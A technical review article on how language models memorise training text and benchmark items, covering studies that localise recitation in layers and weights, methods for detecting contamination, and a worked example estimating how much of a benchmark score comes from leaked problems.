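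The researchers stopped the model after each step of its reasoning and measured the probability of each option. When the model ended up choosing the original answer, the planted answer was often more probable at first but became less so as the reasoning went on. When the model chose the planted answer, that answer was more probable throughout. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that written reasoning can overcome a memorised answer.

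Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning dominates more in maths and logic, in larger models and after reinforcement learning. Their measurements don't quite support this. In all three cases, models followed the planted answer less often, but they also followed the line added to their reasoning less often. If the balance had shifted from memory towards reasoning, we might expect them to follow the added line more often. The simpler interpretation is that these models were harder to mislead with either method.

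The same is true of FARL, a training method that the researchers propose. It alternates reinforcement learning with steps that make the model forget memorised answers. When the two disturbances conflicted, R1-Llama-8B followed the added line 19.7% of the time after this training and the planted answer 23.4% of the time. Both rates were lower than before the training, but among the answers that followed one or the other, the share that followed the planted answer rose slightly, from 50% to 54%.

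The added line is also a poor substitute for reasoning because it appeals to an expert without giving an argument. A model that ignores it may be relying more heavily on its own reasoning. Changing a number in the middle of a calculation would test more directly whether the final answer depends on the steps.

A tester also can't use the rates to work out how much of a benchmark score comes from memory. The researchers trained each model on the wrong answers for eight passes, and a different number would presumably have changed the result. A leak in pretraining is usually much weaker and has more time to fade. The experiment also includes only questions the models could already answer, so it leaves out the questions that matter most for score inflation, which are those a model would get wrong if it hadn't seen them in training.

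Wang, Li and colleagues also looked for the attention heads in R1-Llama-8B involved in the choice. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They selected the 5% of heads whose activity best predicted whether the model would give a planted answer to maths and logic questions, then copied their activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying in the other direction produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads.

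The effect is so large that these heads almost certainly influence the answer. It is less certain whether they determine if the model uses memory or reasoning, because the copied activity comes from a run that had already favoured one of the answers. The heads may only carry that answer to the end of the text, however the model arrived at it.

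## Finding the layers and weights that recall training text

Copying the activity of a few attention heads from one model to another can change an answer, but in that experiment researchers had planted the answer first. Researchers can also use component attribution to look for the parts of an ordinary model that recall its training text. They start with passages that the model continues word for word when given the beginning. They then alter one part of the model, such as a layer or a group of weights, and test the model again on those passages and on some benchmarks. If the model recites less of the passages but its benchmark scores stay about the same, the altered part probably matters more for recall than for whatever the benchmarks measure.

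Recitation is much easier to disrupt than multiple-choice performance, because a single wrong token can end it. Damage that slightly lowers a model's accuracy on each token might hardly affect a multiple-choice score, because the right option only has to stay more probable than the others. Recitation can therefore fail even if the altered part stores no text.

### Attention and MLP layers

Nearly all language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. With $X$ the table of token vectors, and leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

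$$X'=X+\mathrm{Attention}(X),\qquad X''=X'+\mathrm{MLP}(X').$$

Each part adds to the vectors instead of replacing them, so a model can often keep working when one part is missing.

For each token, an attention head scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might give a weight of 0.6 to "France", 0.3 to "capital" and 0.1 to "is" itself.

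### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, replaced the attention weights in one layer at a time with the identity matrix, so that each token attends only to itself. In the example, "is" would receive no information from "France" or "capital" in that layer. They avoided setting the attention output to zero because that changes the vectors so much that the model produces gibberish.

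They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. For each family, they collected 15,000 passages from the training data that models of every size had largely memorised. The Pythia models had to produce 32 tokens after a 32-token opening, and the GPT-Neo models had to produce 50 tokens after a 150-token opening.

Bypassing a late layer, especially one in the last quarter of the model, often cut recitation sharply and barely changed the benchmark scores. Bypassing an early layer also stopped recitation, but it usually reduced benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing, and the model could no longer write coherent text. In larger models, recitation dropped less when one late layer was bypassed. Bypassing all the attention layers in a quarter of the model at once nearly eliminated exact recitation in every model, and the benchmark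 scores fell least when those layers were in the last quarter.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. But bypassing attention in any quarter of the layers stopped recitation, so that result alone doesn't single out the later ones. The later layers differ from the rest in that the model can do without their attention on the benchmarks.

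The conclusion therefore depends on the benchmarks measuring generalisation well, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do. Menta and colleagues don't report checking whether the Pile contained any of the test questions, so the model could have memorised some of the answers it still got right. Bypassing the very first layer also sometimes left a high benchmark score even though the model could no longer produce a coherent sequence, which shows that a badly damaged model can score well on these tests.

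They also found that scores fell by a smaller percentage on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which they class as reasoning tests, than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which they class as language understanding tests. Guessing may explain part of this difference. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that starts at 70% and ends up guessing still scores about 50%, a loss of only 29%. On LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, so one that guesses will lose almost all of its score.

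The paper also includes theorems about how much a bypass can change the model. Let $v$ be a layer's normal output for the last token and $v_{\text{bypass}}$ its output with attention bypassed. Then

$$\lVert v_{\text{bypass}}-v\rVert\le(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\text{error},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention the last token gives to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and any other token's, and $W$ is a linear approximation of the MLP. The next layer can multiply this difference by up to $(1+\lVert W_{\text{next}}\rVert)(1+\alpha_{\text{next}})$, so an early change has more layers in which to grow.

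These are only upper bounds, so an early bypass with a bound of 10 might change the output less than a late one with a bound of 5. The proof also assumes that the bypass alters only the last token's vector, when it alters other tokens' vectors too. And the theorems aren't about memorised text, so they give no reason why a late bypass would harm recitation in particular, and the evidence for the late layers comes from the experiments.

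### Removing the directions with the least curvature

Unlike Menta and colleagues, who left the MLPs unchanged, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the MLP weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They chose what to remove based on loss curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction.

To estimate the curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at the outputs, and computed the two tables of K-FAC, the approximation that also makes influence functions practical:

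$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Each table has principal directions (eigenvectors). The eigenvalue $\mu_j$ of $A$ is the average squared size of the inputs along direction $v_j$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $G$ is the average squared gradient along direction $u_i$. The approximate curvature for the pair is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which is high when inputs often point along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$.

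The edit expresses the weight matrix in terms of these pairs, with $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$ as the amount of each. It keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the matrix from the set $S$ that it kept:

$$W_{\text{new}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in S}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top.$$

Suppose a small matrix has $\lambda=(3,1)$ and $\mu=(4,1)$. The total curvature is $(3+1)\times(4+1)=20$.

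| Pair $(i,j)$ | Curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$ | Share of total | Amount $C_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 12 | 60% | 2 |
| (2,1) | 4 | 20% | 1 |
| (1,2) | 3 | 15% | 5 |
| (2,2) | 1 | 5% | 3 |

If the target is 60%, the edit keeps only the pair (1,1). It discards (1,2), although that pair has the largest amount in the matrix, because changing it would affect the average loss much less than changing (1,1).

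### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights that store it can ruin the recitation. Merullo and colleagues agree that this holds for a single example, but they remove the flat directions because their tables average over many texts. In that average, the directions used to memorise individual texts are flatter than those that many texts share.

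Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 texts, each using its own direction in the weights. All the texts also use a shared direction, perhaps for grammar. For any one text, the curvature is 100 along its own direction, 1 along the shared direction, and zero along the other 999 texts' directions. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, the curvature is $100/1000=0.1$ along each text's own direction but still 1 along the shared one. Removing the flattest directions would therefore remove the memorised texts and keep the grammar.

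Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but this measure of curvature can't be negative. The difference matters for text with many copies. If 50 of the 1,000 texts were the same passage, the average curvature along its direction would be 5, and the edit would keep it. In the samples the paper prints, the edited 7-billion-weight model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution correctly, but not the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. Two passages are weak evidence, but for the same reason the edited model might still recall a benchmark question copied across hundreds of websites.

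Measurements inside the model support the general idea. At the input to one MLP in OLMo 2 7B, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

### What the edit removed

In OLMo 2 7B, the team edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on 500 memorised passages from the training data, where it had to produce 48 tokens after a 64-token opening, and on 512 historical quotations, where it had to produce the last eight tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how well the model predicts other text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 19 equally likely tokens.

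| OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which weights to switch off. It did well on passages like those it had learned from, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. The curvature edit transferred much better, but it raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, an extra loss of about 0.18 per token.

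The SVD edit's results make it less clear how much curvature matters. This edit discards the directions of the weight matrix with the smallest singular values, without using gradients or any text. On the 7-billion-parameter model it did about as well as the curvature edit, and the 1.4-point gap on the quotations is within sampling error. The curvature edit did clearly better on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which could still recite 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two sets of directions may overlap, but didn't test this directly.

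Some of the text also remained in the model. After the curvature edit, the model correctly recited an average of 6.6 tokens in a row, but changing the position of the prompts raised this to 13.3. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the passages, and they expect some to return with further training.

The cleanest evidence for the method comes from images. The team trained a classifier on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising. It reproduced 81.6% of these labels before the edit and 3.5% after. The edited model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

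For the language model, Merullo and colleagues compared accuracy before and after the edit on several types of question:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

An open-book question comes with a text that contains the answer, while a closed-book question has to be answered from memory. The team ran TriviaQA both ways. After the edit, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without the source text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edit evidently harmed recall of facts more than reading, which a general loss of ability wouldn't easily explain.

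### Was the lost arithmetic memorised?

Mathematical ability declined more than any other skill. Accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy on maths fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science stayed at about 26%.

One GSM8K problem shows what went wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added the three numbers to get 260. After the edit, it wrote exactly the same reasoning, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave 220.

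Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model had memorised its sums and that the edit removed them, but they also suggest that the model may calculate with precise mechanisms that little other text uses. Like memorised sums, such a mechanism would have low average curvature, so the edit would damage it even if it worked for any numbers. The edit removes anything that only a few texts rely on, including memorised passages.

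BalancedSubnet's results are some evidence that arithmetic doesn't depend on the same weights as recitation. It removed nearly all recitation of the training passages, but the model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 27.2% with BalancedSubnet and to 11.6% with the curvature edit. The evidence isn't decisive, because BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations in place and may also have left any memorised sums.

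The results for facts show that surviving the edit doesn't rule out memorisation either. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. The model must have memorised both kinds of fact. Recall of the cities probably survived because they come up more often in the training text, although the team could only rank the facts roughly by frequency.

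To help settle the question about arithmetic, researchers could use Infini-gram's exact counts to find sums that OLMo 2 gets right but that never appear in its training text. If the edit reduced accuracy on those sums as much as on common ones, the loss of memorised sums couldn't explain the drop in arithmetic performance. Without such a test, the 22.8-point fall on GSM8K is not an estimate of how much of the score depended on memorisation.

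The choice of layers is a further limitation. Calculating the curvature requires no examples of memorised text, but the team needed them to choose which layers to edit. They tried combinations of up to three of the model's 32 MLP layers and compared them on half of their known memorised passages. A tester would have to repeat this for each new model, which is difficult if the training corpus is secret. The table of retained skills also describes an edit to three layers that the team chose because editing them suppressed recitation well. Editing other layers might have spared arithmetic or harmed logic.

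### An attention head that picks out rare words

These experiments found that recitation depends on attention in the last quarter of the model and on MLPs somewhat after the middle. By contrast, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradients of the loss were concentrated more in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for paragraphs the model had not memorised. The study used GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers, and 442 memorised paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model could recite exactly.

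One attention head near the bottom of the model gave most of its attention to the rarest words in a paragraph. The correlation between its attention and word frequency was −0.97. Rare words also mattered for recitation. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, reduced the number of correctly recited tokens by 45. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

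To check the location, they adjusted only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, aiming to disrupt memorised paragraphs and leave other text alone. This removed recitation at least as well as adjusting every weight, with less effect on the other text. Adjusting a random 0.1% didn't work. Experiments like this need that comparison to rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would have stopped the recitation. Even so, they often found it difficult to leave the other paragraphs unchanged.

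### Do the methods find the right place?

A method that removes a text from a model has not necessarily found where the model stores it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that editing a fact in its supposed location worked no better than editing it elsewhere. Chang, Thomason and Jia therefore built a test where the location is known. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they trained a small random set of MLP weights until the model had memorised it, and kept all the other weights fixed. They then checked how many of the trained weights each of five localisation methods could find.

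A second test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. The team switched off the neurons (the intermediate values an MLP computes) that each method picked out. They then counted the tokens the model predicted correctly when given the true text before each one, so that one error couldn't affect later predictions. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. With the best method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage.

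The methods can therefore find neurons that matter for recalling a passage, but those neurons also helped with other memorised passages. Chang, Thomason and Jia found no method that could remove one passage and leave the others intact. This is a serious obstacle to switching off the memory of a single leaked question and testing whether the model can still answer it.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied how models memorise a single label for a text instead of a long passage, which is closer to memorising a leaked multiple-choice answer. They changed 15% of the training labels at random in 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then fine-tuned four small models on the data. To fit the changed examples, the models had to memorise the wrong label for each text.

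They first checked four localisation methods on models where only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Replacing layers with those of a model trained on correct labels, or retraining them on correctly labelled examples, found the right place almost every time. A method based on gradients and another that trained a classifier on the model's internal states were less reliable, and their top choice was right only a little over 60% of the time. This weakens the gradient evidence for the lower layers in GPT-Neo 125M, although Stoehr and colleagues' adjustment of selected weights also points to those layers.

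When all the layers were trainable, changing any one of them usually reversed less than 15% of the memorisation that replacing or retraining the whole model would reverse. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, full reversal required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more on average, but this varied with the task. The better a model generalised on a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorising the exceptions.

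Their measurements of the internal states suggest why an early change works better. A mislabelled example starts near its true class and moves a little closer to the wrong one in each layer. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented this movement in every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few. By the later layers, the example has often moved too far for a change to bring it back. The best layers for interrupting memorisation are therefore not necessarily the ones that store the memorised information.

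### Guessed passages and recalled passages

Models may also use different layers to reproduce different kinds of passage. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue that many passages that pass the verbatim test are easy to predict from their openings. One of the newsletter notices in Stoehr and colleagues' examples fits this description. Its opening starts with a sentence inviting readers to sign up for weekly emails and ends by repeating the first half of that sentence, so the model can produce the next few words by copying them from earlier in the prompt.

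Dentan and colleagues trained image-style classifiers to sort passages by the attention weights that three Pythia models produced while processing them. The classifiers had trouble with the categories from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They did much better with three groups: passages the model had not memorised, memorised passages it could mostly guess from the opening, and all other memorised passages, which the team call recalled. Each category's F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and the lowest of these scores rose from 64.7% to 89.0%. Having three groups instead of four explains part of the rise, but the three-group scheme was still well ahead after an adjustment for chance.

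Guessed passages had distinctive attention patterns in the lower layers, while for recalled passages the important patterns were between neighbouring words in the upper layers. If this is right, the lower layers that Stoehr and colleagues pointed to and the upper layers that Menta and colleagues pointed to both matter, but for different passages.

This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The classifiers show that attention differs between the groups, but they don't show that recitation depends on the difference. Dentan and colleagues defined the guessed group partly by how much the continuation resembles the opening, and repeated wording produces diagonal lines in a table of attention weights, so some difference was almost guaranteed. Bypassing each layer separately for guessed and recalled passages would test the explanation directly.

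### Following recitation through training

The most recent study, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At each saved checkpoint, they simulated a training step that included the passage and split its effect on the loss for that passage into three factors:

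$$I=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the change to the weights that comes from one training text. The cosine measures whether the change points in a direction that helps. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 when passages with more than five copies in the corpus were trained on themselves, about 0.25 for memorised passages with five copies or fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model didn't memorise. (It is below 1 because the AdamW training method rescales the gradient.)

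Training on other text tended to undo the memorisation of passages with many copies, mainly in the lower layers, but had almost no effect on memorised passages with few copies. Eichin and colleagues infer that a model needs many copies of some passages to repair this damage, while others are stored where later training rarely disturbs them. Selection may explain some of this difference. A passage with few copies was counted as memorised only if the model could still recall it at the end of training, so passages that later text had overwritten were excluded.

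Eichin and colleagues also found that the contributions to memorisation were spread across the model, with peaks in the lower layers and in the MLPs. But when they selected the most influential internal weights to set to zero, most were in attention layers. Zeroing at most 0.02% of the weights in Pythia 1B stopped nearly all recitation and raised the loss on the comparison passages only modestly. In models with up to 1 billion weights, altering a single attention head was enough. However, they chose the weights using the same passages they tested, and didn't measure how removing the weights affected benchmark performance.

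This result is easier to reconcile with the others if recitation takes several steps in sequence. An early head may identify the passage from its rare words, MLPs in many layers may supply the text, and later attention may carry it to the position where the model predicts the next token. Disabling any of these steps would stop the recitation, which would explain how one small head can be essential even though the memorised text is spread across the model. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

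The study also found that memorisation began early. By step 10,000, within the first tenth of training, Pythia 1B's top prediction was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on BLiMP's grammar tests levelled off at around the same time, between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Memorisation and basic generalisation therefore emerged together, unlike in the experiment with an invented language, where models learned the grammar first and memorised sentences later. BLiMP covers only grammar, so the ability to solve problems may well develop later. But a tester can't assume that an early checkpoint has learned to generalise and has not yet memorised anything.

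## Estimating and reporting the memorised part of a score

What a tester can say about a model's score depends mainly on what the tester has access to.

| Access | Main method | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to retrain | Train with and without the exposed items and all their copies | The number of points that exposure added to the score |
| Weights and training corpus | Find the exposed items and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on similar clean items | The same figure, if the two groups are equally hard and the gain didn't spread to clean items |
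| Weights only | Measure the probabilities the model gives to the test's tokens | Whether the model probably trained on the benchmark or on similar text |
| Answers only | Look for recited text, and try reworded or newly written questions | Whether the model remembers particular items, and whether its score depends on their wording |

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 500 multiple-choice maths problems and a model gets 337 of them right, or 67.4%. The model's weights and training corpus are public, but the tester can't yet afford to retrain it. The tester searches the corpus for matching strings, then for passages with similar meanings, and checks the candidates by hand. The tester finds 60 of the problems in the corpus, with their answers.

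The model solves 51 of the 60 exposed problems (85%) and 286 of the other 440 (65%). But the exposed problems may be easier than the rest, so the tester pairs each one with a clean problem of similar topic, length and difficulty. The tester can rate difficulty using models that finished training before the benchmark came out, and chooses the pairs before looking at the new model's answers. The new model solves 42 of the 60 matched clean problems (70%).

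The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{60}+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{60}}=0.075,$$

or 7.5 points. Exposed problems make up 12% of the benchmark, so the estimated score inflation is $0.12\times15=1.8$ points, or 9 correct answers. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 3.6 points. Without exposure, the model would have scored about 65.6%. Comparing the exposed problems with all 440 clean ones would have put the inflation at 2.4 points.

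Adding more clean problems would narrow the interval only to a limit, because the 60 exposed problems alone contribute a standard error of 4.6 points. Pairing each exposed problem with a closely matched clean one helps more. If the model solves only the exposed problem in 12 pairs, only the clean one in 3, and both or neither in the rest, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{12+3-9^2/60}\,/\,60$, or 6.2 points, and the interval for the inflation shrinks to between 0.4 and 3.2 points.

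*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* includes a useful check on such matches. The tester trains a classifier to tell exposed items from clean ones using only the text of the questions. If it succeeds, the groups differ in some way besides exposure. In six of the paper's own comparisons, the two groups came from different collections of text, and the classifier's AUC was about 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With only 120 problems, the check would catch only obvious differences.

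### Using attribution to plan a retraining check

The estimate of 1.8 points assumes that training on the 60 problems didn't help with the other 440. Retraining can test this, and attribution can help the tester choose which training data to remove first.

The tester ranks the training documents by their influence on each of the 60 answers, using the log-odds loss so that well-learned answers don't get artificially low influence scores. Some of the top documents may be reworded solutions that the search missed. The tester adds these to the list of leaked pages and retrains from a checkpoint saved before the model reached any page on the list. One run leaves out the listed pages, and another leaves out the same amount of random text to show how much the score changes when unrelated text is removed.

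Suppose the model trained without the leaked pages solves 44 of the 60 exposed problems and 280 of the 440 clean ones. That is 13 fewer correct answers, or 2.6 points, and 6 of the 13 are on clean problems. The first estimate would have left out those 6, but they could also be due to chance. If two runs on the same data would differ on 25 problems, the difference between their totals has a standard error of 5 problems, or 1 point. Averaging over four pairs of runs would halve that standard error.

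The 1.8 points can't be calculated from the influence scores alone, because those scores predict changes in probability, while a benchmark score depends on how many answers are right. Suppose removing the leaked pages would lower the probability of the correct option from 0.95 to 0.60 on one problem, and from 0.52 to 0.45 on another, where a wrong option would rise to 0.50. The pages have more influence on the first problem, where the log-probability falls by 0.46, than on the second, where it falls by 0.14. But the model would still get the first problem right, so only the second adds to the inflation. Existing influence estimates are also far too rough to predict which answers would change, especially when a problem has many copies.

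### How much exposure a test can detect

If the corpus is secret, the tester can't count the exposed problems and has to look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. A common approach is to compare the model's loss on the benchmark with its loss on similar text that it can't have trained on. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* works out how many items such a test needs. The calculation uses the test's efficacy,

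$$e=\frac{|\text{average score on seen items}-\text{average score on unseen items}|}{\text{standard deviation on unseen items}},$$

where the score can be the loss or any other measurement. If a share $\alpha$ of the benchmark leaked, the average over all its items shifts by $\alpha e$ standard deviations. With $m$ independent items, chance moves that average by about $1/\sqrt m$. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting exposure, the smallest detectable share is about

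$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt m}.$$

With 500 items, this is 11% for an efficacy of 1 and 22% for an efficacy of 0.5. In the worked example, 60 of the 500 problems (12%) leaked. A test with an efficacy of 1 would detect this about 85% of the time, but one with an efficacy of 0.5 would detect it only 38% of the time, so its most likely result would be "no evidence of contamination".

Efficacy depends on what leaked. The paper gives results for Pythia 160M after further training on four copies of questions from SQuAD. The last column applies the formula to them:

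| What the training data contained | Effect on loss (standard deviations) | Smallest detectable share of 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 11% |
| Reworded questions | 0.70 | 16% |
| Questions with the words shuffled | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answers only | −0.01 | None |

The reworded set had only 138 questions, against 200 in the others, so the comparison is approximate. The bottom row is the most worrying, since a leaked answer key might raise a score without detectably changing the loss. The paper also proves that if seen and unseen items look the same in everything the tester can measure, no test can detect exposure, however many items it uses.

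The formula underestimates how many items are needed when exposure has a strong effect and the estimate is therefore small. In nine comparisons that passed the paper's validity checks, it gave estimates of 14 to 72 items for 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the planned test on known seen and unseen items worked better. The resulting item counts gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight cases. The simulation produced no recommended number in the ninth, where the chosen measurement had stopped working on new items. All the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights.

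Detecting exposure is also much easier than measuring how widespread it is. The paper derives a guaranteed lower bound on the exposed share, but the bound was always zero with realistic numbers of items. Showing that at least 10% to 20% of a benchmark had leaked would have required about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

The $m$ in the formula counts independent items. Several versions of one question count as one item, because a model that has memorised one version will probably get the others right too. Repeated answers to the same question also count once. If the 500 problems were really 100 problems in five versions each, the smallest detectable share at an efficacy of 1 would rise from 11% to 25%. Near-duplicates also widen the interval around the inflation estimate. If the 60 exposed problems were 20 groups of three, and the model always got all three problems in a group right or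 all three wrong, the standard error of the gap would be 9.9 points instead of 7.5, and the interval for the inflation would run from −0.5 to 4.1.

### CoDeC

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure the model's average log-probability on a question, then put another question from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. With $\Delta(x_i)$ the change for question $i$, the score is the share of questions on which the added example made the model less confident:

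$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\Delta(x_i)<0].$$

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually raises a model's confidence, because it shows the format and style of what follows. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned the style. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the extra text also disrupts its recall.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, and the scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. As few as 100 questions gave a stable score. Some unseen datasets reached 60%, so they treat a score as a warning on its own only if it is above 80%, and they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

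The 99.9% may partly reflect the choice of datasets. The seen datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and web pages, so the two groups differed in more than whether the models had been trained on them. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the score for that dataset always rose above 90%. This is strong evidence that CoDeC responds to training, although the effect of fine-tuning is much more recent than that of a few copies early in pretraining.

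Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also gave it a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish leaked test questions from legitimate practice questions in the same style. It would probably also miss the leak in the worked example. If confidence fell on 95% of the exposed problems and 15% of the clean ones, the score would be $0.12\times95+0.88\times15$, or about 25%. That is about ten points above a clean model's score but far below the warning level.

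CoDeC detects exposure to a dataset or to similar text. It doesn't estimate how many correct answers depended on that exposure or trace an answer to a document.

### Lowering a contaminated score without retraining

Inference-time decontamination alters how a contaminated model processes the questions, to lower its score to what a clean model would get. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, do this with a small network that changes each number in the vectors representing the question's tokens by at most 0.001. They train the network to make the model's output resemble that of a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning.

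To test the method, they fine-tuned three models on general instructions mixed with benchmark questions, repeating each leaked question three times. They also fine-tuned clean versions without the questions. These are the results on leaked MMLU questions:

| Model | Clean version (%) | Contaminated (%) | After decontamination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 89.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
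| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |

The method removed almost all of the inflation for Mistral and about half of it for the other two models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the decontaminated models still scored 6 to 25 points above the clean ones. Accuracy on a benchmark that hadn't leaked fell by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Bypassing attention in some layers, the technique Menta and colleagues used to stop recitation, lowered that accuracy by 6 to 24 points.

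These errors are small compared with inflation of 30 or 40 points on the leaked questions, but large compared with the 1.8 points in the worked example. With errors like those for Llama 3, the method would leave in about 2.0 points of inflation from the exposed problems and wrongly subtract about 3.6 points for the clean ones.

Imitating a reference model could also remove real improvement. If fine-tuning had made a model better at maths, pulling its answers back towards the earlier version could undo that gain along with the memorised answers. The experiments don't address this problem, because Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the clean versions only on general instructions, which gave those versions no such gain to lose. Their method reduces the effect of exposure, and only on models whose weights the tester has. Like CoDeC, it doesn't identify the training text behind an answer.

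### Judging from answers alone

A tester who sees only a model's answers can try rewording the questions, but a score that barely changes is weak evidence that nothing leaked. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, a contaminated Llama 3 correctly answered 98.6% of the leaked TruthfulQA questions and 98.1% of the reworded versions. Comparing accuracy on questions from before and after the training cut-off is also unreliable, because the result depends on how the questions were written.

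Recited text is better evidence, and at least one leading laboratory now looks for it systematically. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, in April 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. According to *swe bench*, a page of online notes on the card, Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each fix Mythos Preview wrote for SWE-bench's programming tasks was memorised. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the probability, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce doesn't count. A simpler rule-based check looks for word-for-word overlap.

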